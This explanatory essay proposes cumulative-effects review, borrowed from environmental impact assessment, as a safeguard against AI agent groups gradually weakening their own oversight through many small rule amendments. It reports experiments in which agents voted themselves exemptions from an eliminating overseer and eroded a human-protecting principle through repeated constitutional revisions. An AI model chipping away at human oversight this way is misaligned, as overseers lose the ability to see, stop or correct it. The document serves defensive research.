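# Cumulative-effects review of amendments to oversight rules

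## What is a cumulative-effects review of rule changes, and what is it for?

A cumulative-effects review of rule changes is a procedure for judging a proposed change together with all the changes made since a chosen starting point. In an ordinary amendment procedure, voters compare the proposed wording with the current rule and decide which they prefer. In a cumulative-effects review, reviewers also compare the proposed wording with the rules as they stood at the starting point, and count all the earlier changes. The method comes from environmental assessment, where an official deciding whether to approve another dam tries to account for the dams already on the river.

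Oversight rules are the rules people use to keep control of AI agents, which are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out many-step tasks with little human prompting. Researchers have begun to let groups of agents write rules. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), assemblies of agents drafted 40 constitutions and voted on each clause. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents were each given the current constitution of their simulated society and invited to propose amendments. A group of agents with that kind of power over its own oversight could gradually weaken it through many amendments, none of them alarming on its own. A cumulative-effects review is a proposed safeguard against this. Nobody appears to have published a trial of one among AI agents, so for now the case for it rests on reasoning, some arithmetic, and analogies from fields that faced the problem earlier.

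### The basic terms

An **oversight rule** lets humans see, approve, stop, reverse or audit what AI agents do, or governs changes to such rules. One example is a requirement that a person approve any payment above $500 before an agent makes it. The definition includes rules for changing other rules because agents can weaken the payment rule without editing it, by halving the number of votes needed to change it.

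An **amendment** is a formal change to a written rule, made by the procedure the rules provide. For example, the club's members might vote at their annual meeting to raise the £200 limit to £250. A treasurer who ignores the limit has broken the rule without amending it, so a review of amendments will not detect the breach.

The **baseline** is the state of the rules with which voters or reviewers compare a proposed amendment. Suppose that a year later someone at the club proposes £300. That is a rise of a fifth from the current £250, but a rise of half from the original £200. A fixed baseline, such as the original £200, stays the same from one amendment to the next, while a moving baseline, such as the current £250, is updated to the amended rules each time an amendment passes. Other baselines are possible, and much of what a review can detect depends on which one it uses.

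The **cumulative effect** is the combined effect of a proposed change and all earlier ones, including their interactions. Suppose the club ends up with a limit of £600, and separately decides to have its accounts audited every third year to save on fees. Under the old rules, a dishonest treasurer who made one payment a month on his own signature could take £2,400 before an audit. The higher limit and the longer gap between audits would each triple that sum on their own, but together they multiply it by nine, to £21,600. Members who voted on the changes at different meetings, considering only one each time, would not have seen the ninefold increase.

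A cumulative-effects review judges a proposed change by the combined effect that it and all earlier amendments since the baseline would have on oversight. A community needs a ledger and a loss limit for this. The ledger is a running record of what each amendment has done to oversight. The loss limit is the largest total loss of oversight since the baseline that may pass without outside approval, meaning approval that the voters cannot grant themselves.

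### Why well-meaning agents might vote for less oversight

This can happen even when no agent wants to escape control. Suppose a group of agents handles invoices, and each invoice needs human approval at two separate points. The second approver has not rejected anything for months, and every invoice waits an hour for her. An agent proposes dropping the second check. This would immediately save an hour per invoice, which everyone can measure, but errors will slip through later, perhaps in somebody else's work.

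The proposal to drop the second check can look reasonable in a trial even if it makes uncaught errors much more common. Suppose one invoice in a thousand contains a serious error and each check independently catches 90% of errors. With both checks, one invoice in 100,000 goes out wrong. With only one, it is one in 10,000, ten times as many. But if the agents try the new arrangement on a thousand invoices, there is about a 90% chance that no error gets through and the second check looks redundant.

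Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes the same problem in workplaces. Workers look for ways to save effort, managers press for ways to save money, and the two pressures move everyday practice toward the edge of what is safe. Backup defences hide this movement. When somebody breaches one of several defences, nothing visible happens because the others still hold, so he expected such defences to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates. His main illustration is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely overloaded, those managing passengers let too many people aboard, and operations managers applied time pressure. Each was economising in its own area and could not judge the state of the other defences from there.

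Rasmussen was writing about people who drift away from written procedures, not AI agents that vote to change them. His account describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how strongly it would act on agents. Whether agents in experiments do cut their own oversight is a separate empirical question. The difference also makes the reviewer's job a little easier, because a formal amendment can be recorded in a ledger on the day it passes, while drift leaves no text to record.

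### The tyranny of small decisions

The older idea behind the review comes from economics. In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only reliable way into Ithaca, New York, because it ran in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so travellers took it only when they had to and otherwise went by car, bus or air. The line could not cover its costs and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of people who had usually travelled another way. The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn (1966) named this pattern in *The tyranny of small decisions*. Each traveller had chosen only how to make one trip, but those choices together determined the railway's long-term decision about whether to keep running trains.

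Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints a passage in which Kahn proposes a test. If a hundred consumers each make a small choice and the market combines those choices into one large outcome, it does not follow that the same hundred people "would have voted for that outcome" if asked. A cumulative-effects review turns this test into a procedure by requiring someone, at some point in a series of rule changes, to ask whether people would choose the combined result.

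The website Living Economics, in a summary of the essay, applies the test to the car. Would people 75 years earlier have accepted a machine offering fast private travel if it had come with 40,000 deaths a year, decaying inner cities and endless commuting? The summary also shows how small choices alter the conditions of the next ones, which matters a good deal for oversight. As travellers left the railways, investment and competent managers became harder to attract, service worsened, and driving became the more sensible choice for those who remained. Cuts to oversight could lead to further cuts in a similar way. Humans who see less of what agents do have less evidence with which to object to the next cut, and a check that has lost half its inputs really is less worth keeping.

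William Odum, an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, applied the idea to ecology in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum 1982). Almost half of the coastal marshland of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts, though nobody had planned the overall loss. The Florida Everglades suffered similarly as drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami were added one at a time, and when Odum wrote, he could not see how anyone would reverse the damage. The apparent remedy was stronger decision-makers at higher levels of government, but Odum doubted it would work because such bodies get caught up in their own procedures and leave matters to lower levels by default. Politicians also find it far easier to rule on one tract of land than to settle a policy for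 a whole coast.

Both arguments depend on a claim about what people would have chosen, which is their weakest part. Odum says only that the public would "probably" have supported keeping the marshes, and he cites no survey. Perhaps some of the people who lost the Ithaca train would have refused to pay for it. A review doesn't require this guess, because if a community of agents and the people responsible for it want much lighter oversight, they can openly approve the total change in a single decision.

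Small steps can also lead a single person who has all the facts to an outcome he would reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man wearing a device with 1,001 settings, each sending slightly more current through his body than the last. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Each step is worth taking, yet the steps lead to a level of pain that he would not accept for any amount of money.

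Each week, before he decides, the man in the puzzle may compare all the settings, including the excruciating ones. He knows where the series leads, but he still has a good reason to take the next step because no single step noticeably increases his pain. Similarly, a ledger alone may not protect oversight. Agents could read in it that a third of oversight has been lost, regret this, and still correctly observe that the amendment before them adds almost nothing to the loss. This is why the review has a loss limit, which ends the series whatever the merits of the next amendment.

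### Twenty amendments at 3 per cent

Suppose a community's rules say that no amendment may remove more than 3% of current oversight. If each amendment removes the full 3%, the first leaves 97% of the original oversight, the second leaves 94.1%, and the twentieth leaves 0.97^20, or about 54%, even though all twenty complied with the rule. The reductions even get smaller in absolute terms, with the twentieth removing only 1.7 percentage points of the original amount.

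Now keep the same amendments, measure them against a fixed baseline, and set a loss limit of 10%.

| Amendment | Oversight left | Total lost since the start | Limit of 3% per amendment | Fixed baseline, loss limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 97.0% | 3.0% | passes | passes |
| 2nd | 94.1% | 5.9% | passes | passes |
| 3rd | 91.3% | 8.7% | passes | passes |
| 4th | 88.5% | 11.5% | passes | refused |
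| 20th | 54.4% | 45.6% | passes | not reached |

"Refused" means that the agents cannot pass the fourth amendment by their own vote. They can take it to the outside approver or shrink it to a cut of at most about 1.4% of current oversight. Splitting it into smaller amendments would not help, although it would under the 3% rule, where a cut of nearly 6% fails as one proposal but passes as two. Under the loss limit, agents who cut 1% at a time can pass ten amendments, but the eleventh fails because it would bring the total loss to 10.5%.

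The proposer of the fourth amendment can fairly complain that it is no worse than the first three and fails only because it came later. Any limit on a total will have this effect. The 10% limit is also arbitrary, since nothing special happens to oversight between a loss of 9.9% and one of 10.1%. But the man with the device has no natural stopping place either, and he needs one. Some philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's view that a rational person in such a case needs no stopping point fixed in advance and only has to stop in good time. That may well be true of one person with a steady purpose. In a community where each vote has a different proposer and perhaps different voters, it is hard to say who would be responsible for stopping.

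Rasmussen observed that when designers widen a safety margin, people tend to adapt until they have used it up. Agents might similarly treat a 10% loss limit as a 10% allowance, so whoever sets the limit should choose a loss they could accept permanently.

The single percentage is a large simplification. No instrument measures it directly, and oversight includes separate functions, such as stopping an agent in time and working out afterwards what it did. An amendment that doubles the time a person needs to halt an agent may leave the logs perfect, so an average across functions would show a small loss even though people could in practice no longer stop a fast agent. Multiplying by 0.97 also assumes that each cut takes the same share regardless of earlier cuts, which may not be true when cuts interact, as in the tennis club example.

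### Bans on amendment and higher voting thresholds

A more familiar way to protect rules from the people who live under them is the unamendable clause, a provision that the voters may not change at all. It suits a power that nobody should give up even in part, such as the power to shut an agent down. But it protects only one piece of text. Agents could leave the sentence "a human may stop any agent at any time" in place and still weaken that power by amending the rules on who receives alerts, how many hours a day a person is on duty and how long an agent may take to finish its current operation. A ban on amendment also prevents anyone from fixing a badly drafted clause. A cumulative-effects review leaves every rule open to amendment and counts changes to the surrounding rules along with changes to the central one.

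The second device is a higher voting threshold, or supermajority, such as three-quarters of the votes instead of half. It measures agreement, and it works well against changes that divide the voters. But if each amendment in the worked example saves time and removes a check that seems redundant, all twenty might pass with nine votes in ten. Agents that run on the same underlying model may also tend to agree for that reason alone, and in *Can AI agents make law?* a single family of models played every persona in a given assembly. A high threshold usually applies in both directions, so restoring a removed check would take three-quarters of the votes too, whereas a loss limit does not block amendments that restore oversight.

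Philosophers who write about sticking to plans describe a similar range of devices. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to release him, which is close to an unamendable clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a worker who joins a pension scheme that deducts contributions from her pay automatically and requires a month's notice to leave. She can still change her mind, but no longer on impulse when each contribution falls due. A loss limit with outside approval is more like the pension scheme than the mast.

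A community could use all three devices together, with a ban on removing the power to stop an agent, a supermajority requirement for amendments in general, and a review of their combined effect. The loss limit would count as an oversight rule under the definition above, since it governs how such rules change. An amendment raising it from 10% to 15% would therefore belong in the ledger too.

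## Do AI agents that write their own rules weaken oversight step by step?

Nobody has shown that AI agents that write their own rules weaken oversight step by step. No published experiment appears to have given a group of agents a working set of oversight rules, let them vote repeatedly on changes, and measured how much human control remained. The worry is plausible because experiments have found some of the behaviour it depends on. No study contradicts it, though one deployed agent that revised its own trading rules loosened some and tightened others.

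A series of votes would gradually weaken oversight only if agents judged each amendment mainly against the current rules, accepted losses that come later or fall on others, and made changes mostly in one direction. Researchers have studied these conditions separately, and almost always with rules about something other than human oversight.

### Voting on the current rules

*Internal vs. External* comes closest to studying an ordinary amendment procedure. Each group had six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers placed the groups in three settings: a grid where agents gathered building materials, a game where they paid tokens into a shared pool, and a market. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group decided each one by simple majority without debate. The constitution started blank, and games lasted 40 or 80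 turns, so a group had four or eight rounds of voting.

The prompts for proposing and voting included the current constitution, but no earlier version and no record of what previous amendments had changed. The agents' baseline therefore shifted each time an amendment passed. This is the obvious way to set up a vote, and a real community would probably do the same unless somebody thought to add the history.

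The final constitutions in the study's appendix hint at where such votes can lead. In the best-scoring grid run, the agents set a minimum contribution for everyone, then halved the penalty for missing it and added exemptions. In the best-scoring pool run, the compulsory contribution ended up at 1% of a player's wealth, which the rule's summary describes as a reduction.

Each simulation included an "overseer", an automatic procedure that eliminated the lowest performer every ten turns. In the best-scoring market run, the agents went further and adopted a rule that exempted from elimination any trader with a five-round average of 80% or higher, even one who came last. The exemption had no effect because the overseer was code that the constitution could not change, and exactly two of the six traders survived in every run.

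This is the closest any of these experiments came to agents voting themselves out of oversight, but the evidence is thin. The appendix prints only the final versions of three of the thirty constitutions, selected by score, so readers cannot count how many amendments loosened or tightened a rule. The overseer also eliminated agents rather than supervising them. An agent instructed to survive has a reason to seek an exemption from elimination, whether or not it would seek one from a human who checks its invoices.

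In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted penalties of some kind. They avoided enforcing them at their own expense and left enforcement to the system, which had no mechanism for it, so compliance was voluntary. None of the groups proposed that agents should pay to punish each other, and the researchers take this as a sign that self-governing groups hesitate to sanction their own members. That seems too broad, because the groups did adopt penalties and the market offered no punishing action to propose. A group could keep a strictly worded oversight rule indefinitely in the same way, without anyone applying it.

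The study mainly compared the agents' rules with rules that an outside search program had written and tested in advance. Across 180 runs, which also included groups with no constitution, the outside rules did better in the grid and the pool game. In the pool game they scored 0.472 on an index of productivity, survival and conflict, against 0.376 for the agents' own rules. In the market there was no reliable difference. But when the researchers changed the pool so that contributions destroyed value, the outside rules fell to last place because they still required everyone to contribute everything. Groups that could amend their rules adapted and came first, which a ban on amendments would have prevented.

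### Losses that arrive later

Agents may find it much easier to vote for a loss that comes later, like the errors that follow from dropping a second invoice check. The best evidence comes from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which used a simulated fishery where five agents wrote laws as computer code. Before each vote, software ran the proposed law on a copy of the fishery and showed voters a preview of its effects. If a majority voted for the law, it ran in every later round. Rehm tested eight models from four providers, with five runs per model in each condition.

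When fish were plentiful, lawmaking seemed to help. The share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without any agent starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share rose only from zero to 2.5%. The agents often drafted laws that would have expelled some members to save the rest, then voted them down. When the preview named the agent to be expelled, 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35.4% of limits on catches.

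Rehm then varied when one expulsion law took effect. Approval was 8.3% when the law expelled an agent immediately, so that the preview named the victim, and 54.7% when the expulsion waited for a later round, so that the preview showed no effects. Many voters understood what they were approving. When shown a one-sentence summary of the deferred law, two-thirds mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, and when shown the full code, 80% did. Adding a line that identified the future victim lowered approval only to 32.6%.

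If votes on oversight worked the same way, an accurate description of an amendment would not be enough to protect oversight. Voters could read that errors will become more common, repeat this in their own words, and still approve the amendment. It might help to present the loss as something that has already happened, as a ledger does, but that is a guess, since nobody has repeated the experiment with an oversight rule.

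Some of this effect may not carry over to oversight rules. Naming the future victim reduced approval by 38.6 points when the victim was the voter, but by only 5.5 points when it was another agent. Naming a victim therefore worked mostly by leading voters to protect themselves, and the people who lose from weaker oversight usually have no vote. Specifying the timing looks more promising. When voters were told in the preview that one agent would be expelled immediately, but not which one, approval was still only 15.0%.

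The wording around the vote also mattered. When the lake was failing, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. An oversight experiment with a single prompt could therefore produce almost any result, depending on its wording. Agents also gave surprising weight to procedure. A note that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut approval for expelling another agent by 28 points, while a note that the expelled agent would not survive cut it by 10.

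The agents in the fishery could not change how laws passed, and Rehm lists constitutional amendment among the things still to test. The series of laws were also short, with groups under majority rule enacting an average of 3.73 per run in the harshest setting.

An older simulation suggests that the rules a group starts with also affect how its members talk about changing them. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) had 17 agents debate and legislate over ten sessions, and scored their speech for signs of clinging to power, including calls to change the rules to block opponents. The score was 1.85 under a minimal charter with free debate. It fell to 0.92 under a charter of explicit principles, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator joined the debate. But the agents could not amend the charter, and the researchers had given them traumatic pasts and hidden agendas that encouraged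 bad behaviour. The score is also only indirect evidence of how agents would treat the rules, because it measures what they said about bending them.

### Which way the changes run

Small changes add up to a large loss of oversight only if most of them weaken it. In *AllPath*, Zhang (2026) provides a rare record of an agent operating outside a simulation. The personal trading agent has run since August 2026, trading at live market prices with simulated money. It also keeps a copy of its operator's real holdings, on which it can only advise. Each night it uses Claude Opus 5 to review the day and propose revisions to its own trading strategies.

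For the first two and a half weeks, the operator decided on every proposal from the nightly review, approving four and rejecting two. One of the approved proposals strengthened a control. Some limits on the size of a holding could never take effect because they were written as percentages where the system expected decimals, and the agent corrected them. Both rejected proposals called for buying more shares after a price rise, and one would also have raised the size limits. Both had passed every automatic check, but the operator rejected them because he expected the rally to reverse, which no automatic check could have assessed.

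He then let the agent's nightly revisions take effect without approval if they passed the checks. Over the next five weeks, 56 revisions took effect this way, usually within about two minutes, and none failed the checks. Some changed the price at which the system sells a holding to limit a loss. Moving that price further from the market price allows a bigger loss before the system sells. The agent moved it further away five times and closer four times.

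That count is not evidence of steady loosening, but nine edits are too few to rule it out. Even if each edit had a 70% chance of loosening the limit, five or fewer out of nine would loosen it about 27% of the time. The count also doesn't reflect how much each edit changed the limit.

The agent added 19 rules during those weeks, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same exit rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night and the operator deleted from all four on one day. Zhang does not treat a removal as proof that a rule was bad, since the operator might restructure a strategy for other reasons. The delay still matters because, at the agent's average pace, about a dozen more revisions took effect across its strategies in eight days, and some could have relied on a rule that the operator was about to delete.

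We can't tell from this whether the agent would have reduced its own supervision, because the software prevented it from trying. A revision could change a strategy's reasoning and trading rules, but not who had to approve its trades or whether the system monitored it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes a less rigid arrangement for groups of agents from different makers. The higher-order rules could be amended through a more demanding procedure, and systems separate from the agents would enforce them. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial of agents amending those rules.

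Oversight of the trading agent lapsed even though its rules had not been revised. All four of its live strategies were in draft status for days, so nothing was monitoring them and their loss limits were off, but every screen showed them as normal. The operator found the problem by checking manually.

The study covers seven and a half weeks and one operator, who is also its first author. The market changed between the two periods, so the study cannot establish which arrangement was safer. The trading agent also had no rivals, and competition may be what pushes changes in one direction.

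*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) builds that pressure into a simulation. Language-model agents run farms, trade barley and hops to make beer, and divide the beer between humans and their own expansion. Each agent has a short constitution, which in the simplest version requires it to return at least half the beer to humans. After every round, each agent revises its constitution based on the results. Farms that invest more in expansion are more likely to take over farms that die.

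The commitment to share with humans disappeared quickly in this version. It lasted longer when agents also refused to trade with those who did not share, but eventually collapsed too. The most durable constitution required agents to share, and to shut out those who did not, only while enough others did the same.

This is the clearest case so far of agents using repeated revisions to erode a principle that protects humans. Chassang describes agents weakening the principle, merging it with goals about growth, or replacing it with practical tips. They could replace it with tips without intending to drop it. A constitution in the simulation has room for only a fixed number of short principles, so a useful note about seeds competes for space with a duty to humans. An oversight rule would compete for space in the same way in any document with a length limit.

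But the simulation rewards the erosion it produces, because sharing slows a farm's growth by design and the revision stage exists to improve productivity. Each agent also edits its own constitution without a vote, and the principle at stake concerns beer rather than human control. The result makes it more plausible that oversight would erode if agents that escaped it did better than the rest. It is unknown how often real deployments favor such agents.

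### Whether a repeal restores the old behaviour

A community might accept some risk from bad amendments if it could always repeal them. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested a similar situation in single agents by examining what remains after somebody reverses one change. The paper also uses the term "compositional drift" for reasonable updates that add up to behaviour nobody authorised. This is close to the worry about amendments, but it is broader than what the experiments test.

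In the first experiment, a model had a written self-description with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed. He then restored the original description but kept the memories. The agent's score for the decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0, then fell only to 5.4 after the reversal, so 68% of the change remained. The experiment used five tasks and one model family, and another model from that family did the scoring.

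In a second experiment, Tallam collected 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 across ten tasks, this time measuring how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's answer to the same task. After the reversal, nearly 80% of the movement remained in both models.

That result may have little to do with memory, although it looks like strong confirmation. The new description had moved the answers by a similar amount before any memories were added, and the memories were 50 generic technical questions and answers that Tallam supplied. Perhaps any extra text in the prompt would have shifted the answers as much. Tallam says the pilot cannot separate the two explanations, because no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. The pilot also compared each original answer with itself, so it does not show how much two answers to an identical prompt would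 differ.

For now, it is reasonable to suspect that repealing an amendment may not fully undo its effects when agents keep memories from when it was in force. A ledger that recorded only the rules' wording would show such a repeal as a complete recovery.

### The missing experiment

The main obstacle to testing for gradual weakening is that nobody seems to have started the agents with real oversight rules. Those rules would need to impose a burden the agents can measure, such as an hour's wait for approval, and the agents would need the power to change them. The number of votes is less of an obstacle. *Internal vs. External* already ran groups through eight rounds, and a loss of 3% per round would leave about 78% of the original oversight after that many.

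*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer simulation of five towns, each run for 15 days, in which agents could add to the rules with 70% of the vote. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed several. The towns had identical starting conditions, but outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the death of the entire population. With only one town per condition, it is hard to know how much of this variation came from the models and how much from chance, so a test of oversight would need several towns of each kind. The platform records every proposal and vote, so researchers could follow an oversight rule through all its amendments.

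Such an experiment should also compare baselines. Half the groups could see only the current rules when they vote, and the other half could also see the original rules and the total change since then. Researchers could replay the same test cases after each vote to measure what humans could still see or stop. If groups with only the current rules restored checks as often as they removed them, that would be evidence against gradual weakening. If both halves cut oversight equally, the worry about weakening would be justified, but showing agents the original rules would do little to prevent it.

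Researchers could start with a simpler experiment that uses Rehm's method and holds a single amendment fixed. They could ask agents to vote on removing one human check, and vary only whether the ballot states the loss of oversight since the last amendment or since the original rules.

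## How does environmental assessment judge harm that builds up?

Assessors judge harm that builds up by choosing something worth protecting, such as a salmon run, and adding together everything that affects it. Officials read an environmental impact assessment, a study of what a proposed dam, mine or road would do to its surroundings, before deciding whether to approve the project. Ordinary assessments treat damage from earlier projects as part of the background. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, point out that cumulative assessments instead identify the other people who have contributed to the damage or soon will. They searched the national laws of 195 countries and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113.

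### What the law tells assessors to count

Interim US guidelines from 1970 described the effects of many federal decisions as "individually limited but cumulatively considerable", a phrase quoted in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). The Council, a White House office, gave the idea a legal definition in regulations published in the Federal Register (1978). Under the entry for *Cumulative impact* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an assessor adds the proposed action's effects to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever is responsible for them. The definition also covers actions that are minor individually but significant together. The US government has since repealed these regulations, as Caltrans' *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* notes.

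Canada's *Impact Assessment Act* (2019) requires an assessment to consider the cumulative effects a project would probably have "in combination with other physical activities that have been or will be carried out". The assessment must also consider "the result of any interaction between those effects", which include the effects of accidents. The Canadian wording seems narrower about the future, because it refers only to activities that will happen. But the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) tells applicants to include future projects that are certain and, generally, those that are reasonably foreseeable.

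Counting everybody's actions is demanding. The Council cites a 1994 government report which found that decisions by more than 400 agencies could affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. An assessor who counted only one agency's decisions would miss most of what was happening there. Neither country's definition sets a limit on the total, so the assessor also has to find one elsewhere.

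### Five withdrawals from one river

The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management* divides the assessment into six steps, while the Council's handbook uses eleven, but the two guides include much the same tasks.

Suppose a river carries 10 cubic metres of water a second in late summer, when salmon swim upstream to spawn. The salmon need a flow of at least 8 cubic metres a second to cross a gravel bar on the way. A canal, a town and a bottling plant already take water upstream of the bar. A paper mill has applied for a permit to take some too, and an orchard owner has announced that he will apply next.

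| Withdrawal | Status | Water taken (m³ per second) | Share of the flow at the time | Flow left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | existing | 0.4 | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| Town | existing | 0.5 | 5.2% | 9.1 |
| Bottling plant | existing | 0.4 | 4.4% | 8.7 |
| Paper mill | proposed | 0.5 | 5.7% | 8.2 |
| Orchard | announced | 0.5 | 6.1% | 7.7 |

No withdrawal takes much more than 6% of the water, but all five together leave too little for the salmon.

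The assessor first chooses the valued components, which are the parts of the environment that people want to protect. Here that is the salmon run rather than the river as a whole, since a river can lose a fifth of its water and still look healthy. A poor choice can hide real harm. The Government of Canada's *Technical Guidance for Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects* (2018) gives the example of a project that would occupy a small part of a deer population's range. The deer would still have plenty of habitat, so an assessor who looked only at the deer could reasonably decide not to study the effect further, even though Indigenous people who hunt in that place would lose it.

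The assessor also has to choose a suitable measure. In another Canadian example, a bird's local habitat is in good condition, but habitat loss in another country is putting pressure on its numbers. An assessor who measured only the local habitat would miss that pressure.

Canadian assessors are supposed to examine every valued component that the project would still harm after efforts to reduce the damage, even if the remaining harm is not significant. The method depends on this rule because, without it, the paper mill's assessor could dismiss a loss of under 6% as insignificant and never consider the other four withdrawals.

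The second step is to set boundaries in space and time. If the assessor measured the flow at the river's mouth, where tributaries had raised it to 100 cubic metres a second, the five withdrawals would amount to about 2% of it. The Canadian guidance calls this mistake "a small drop in a large bucket". A boundary that is too tight instead exaggerates the project's contribution. The assessor of the salmon run therefore has to look at the gravel bar, where the shortage would stop the fish.

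The boundary in time depends on how long the effects last, which may be much longer than the project. The Canadian guidance gives the example of a pulp mill that released mercury for 50 years and closed 25 years ago. Some of its mercury may still be in the fish that local people eat. The assessor of a new reservoir, which would release more mercury, might therefore look back 75 years and forward 30 years, to when the fish should be safe to eat again.

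Next, the assessor lists the other actions that affect the salmon. The orchard is easy to overlook because it has no permit, and if the assessor leaves it out, the mill appears safe because the flow would be 8.2. Under the Canadian framework, however, a project is reasonably foreseeable once its owner has publicly disclosed that they intend to seek approval. The list should also include development that the mill would cause, such as new housing nearby.

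The fourth step is to establish the baseline condition and its trend. Canadian guidance defines the baseline as conditions just before the project, 8.7 in this case, together with a description of how they have changed over time. The Council's handbook compares the project with what would happen if officials did not approve it. Neither uses a fixed baseline, which would be the original 10. Nelson and Shirley argue that choosing a historical baseline can reveal a judgement about what condition people want the environment to be in.

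The assessor looks at the trend because the river may already be changing. If shrinking snowfields reduced the flow by another 0.2 during the mill's lifetime, the mill's withdrawal would bring it down to exactly 8, before the orchard took any water.

### How separate effects combine

The fifth step, estimating the combined effect, is easy on this river because every user takes the same thing from the same place. Such effects are additive, meaning the total is the sum of the parts. The Council on Environmental Quality gives the example of an underground water supply that farms, households and factories all draw down.

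A synergistic effect is greater than the sum of the individual effects. The Government of Canada illustrates this with a caribou herd that migrates between two large areas. One has mostly winter habitat and a small patch of summer habitat, and the other has the reverse. Logging the small patches does little harm if the caribou can still move between the areas. Logging only the corridor between the areas does more harm because it strands the caribou, but they can still use the small patches to get through the year. Logging both the patches and the corridor reduces the number of caribou the land can support by far more than the two separate losses added together.

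Effects can also offset each other. A mine's discharge might reduce a fish population while warm water from a power plant increases it, leaving no measurable change. An assessor who recorded only the net result would not know that the population depended on the plant staying open. A large effect may also hide a small one. For example, warm water from a power plant can hide a smaller plume from a newer project until the plant closes.

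Different kinds of actions can combine to cause harm. Blakley and Russell (2019), in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, mention road building, stream crossings and land clearance, which together can degrade grey wolf habitat. Suppose a logging company on the invented river has cut down the trees that shaded the water. Warmer water holds less oxygen, so the salmon might now need a flow of 8.4 instead of 8. The mill would then leave too little water even without the orchard, and the logging would be part of the cause even though the company took no water.

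Oversight probably behaves more like the caribou's habitat than the river's flow, because human checks often back each other up. Removing either of the two invoice checks described earlier alone adds nine errors per 100,000 invoices. A reviewer who added up the effects would expect removing both to add 18, but it adds 99, because no check is left to catch the errors.

### Thresholds, decisions and monitoring

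In the sixth step, the assessor compares the combined effect with a threshold, the level of stress at which the thing people want to protect starts to deteriorate. For the salmon, the threshold is a flow of 8, and the expected flow of 7.7 is 0.3 below it. Real thresholds are often much harder to determine. When there is no definite threshold, the Council suggests that assessors compare the combined effect with national, regional or local goals, so the result depends partly on how ambitious those goals are.

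Officials then decide whether to refuse the project or approve it with conditions. They could limit the mill and the orchard to 0.35 each, which would leave exactly 8. They could also require the mill to fill a storage pond in winter and stop pumping while the salmon are running. The canal company and the town could save the missing 0.3 by repairing leaks, but the mill's owner can't force them to do so. In such cases, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada asks the applicant to identify who has that authority and report any commitments those parties have made.

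Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a project. *Introducing the Impact Assessment Act's Sustainability-Based Agenda* describes earlier Canadian laws that let officials approve a project despite significant environmental harm if they considered it "justified in the circumstances". Nelson and Shirley observe that decision-makers are generally expected by law to give environmental issues genuine consideration, but not to reach a particular outcome. Officials could therefore approve the mill even if its assessor did everything correctly and predicted the loss of the salmon run.

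The last step is to monitor what happens, because predictions can be wrong and conditions may not work. On the river, this would require a flow gauge at the gravel bar and a yearly salmon count. If fewer fish arrived while the flow stayed above 8, the assessor would have reason to suspect that the threshold was too low. Monitoring does not excuse a poor initial assessment, and the Canadian guidance still calls for enough information beforehand about the likely effects and how to reduce them.

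### From rivers to rules

Real assessments have often fallen well short of this procedure, but each of its steps has a counterpart in a review of oversight rules.

| Step | On the river | In a review of oversight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choose valued components | The salmon run | Oversight functions, such as stopping an agent in time |
| Set boundaries | The gravel bar, for as long as the effects last | All the rules and agents that affect each function, from the baseline onwards |
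| List other actions | Canal, town, bottling plant and orchard | Past amendments and those already proposed |
| Establish baseline and trend | Originally 10, now 8.7 | How well each function worked under the original rules, how well it works now, and whether it is still changing |
| Estimate the combined effect | A flow of 7.7 | The total change in each function, including interactions, as recorded in the ledger |
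| Compare with a threshold | A flow of 8 | The loss limit |
| Decide | Smaller withdrawals, winter storage or refusal | A narrower amendment, a replacement check or referral to the outside approver |
| Monitor | Flow gauge and salmon count | Drills and audits that test whether people can still perform each function |

The comparison is weakest on repairing damage. Unlike an extinct fish species, a deleted rule can be fully restored by a community vote. Under the Canadian guidance, the goal after a project on farmland in the former prairies may only be to return the land to farming, because it may never return to its original state. Reviewers could therefore be somewhat less cautious about amendments than about ecosystems. But restoring a rule does not recover money that agents paid out while it was gone, and Tallam's experiments suggest that agents with memories may keep some of their new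 habits. The agents also have to be willing to vote for the restoration.

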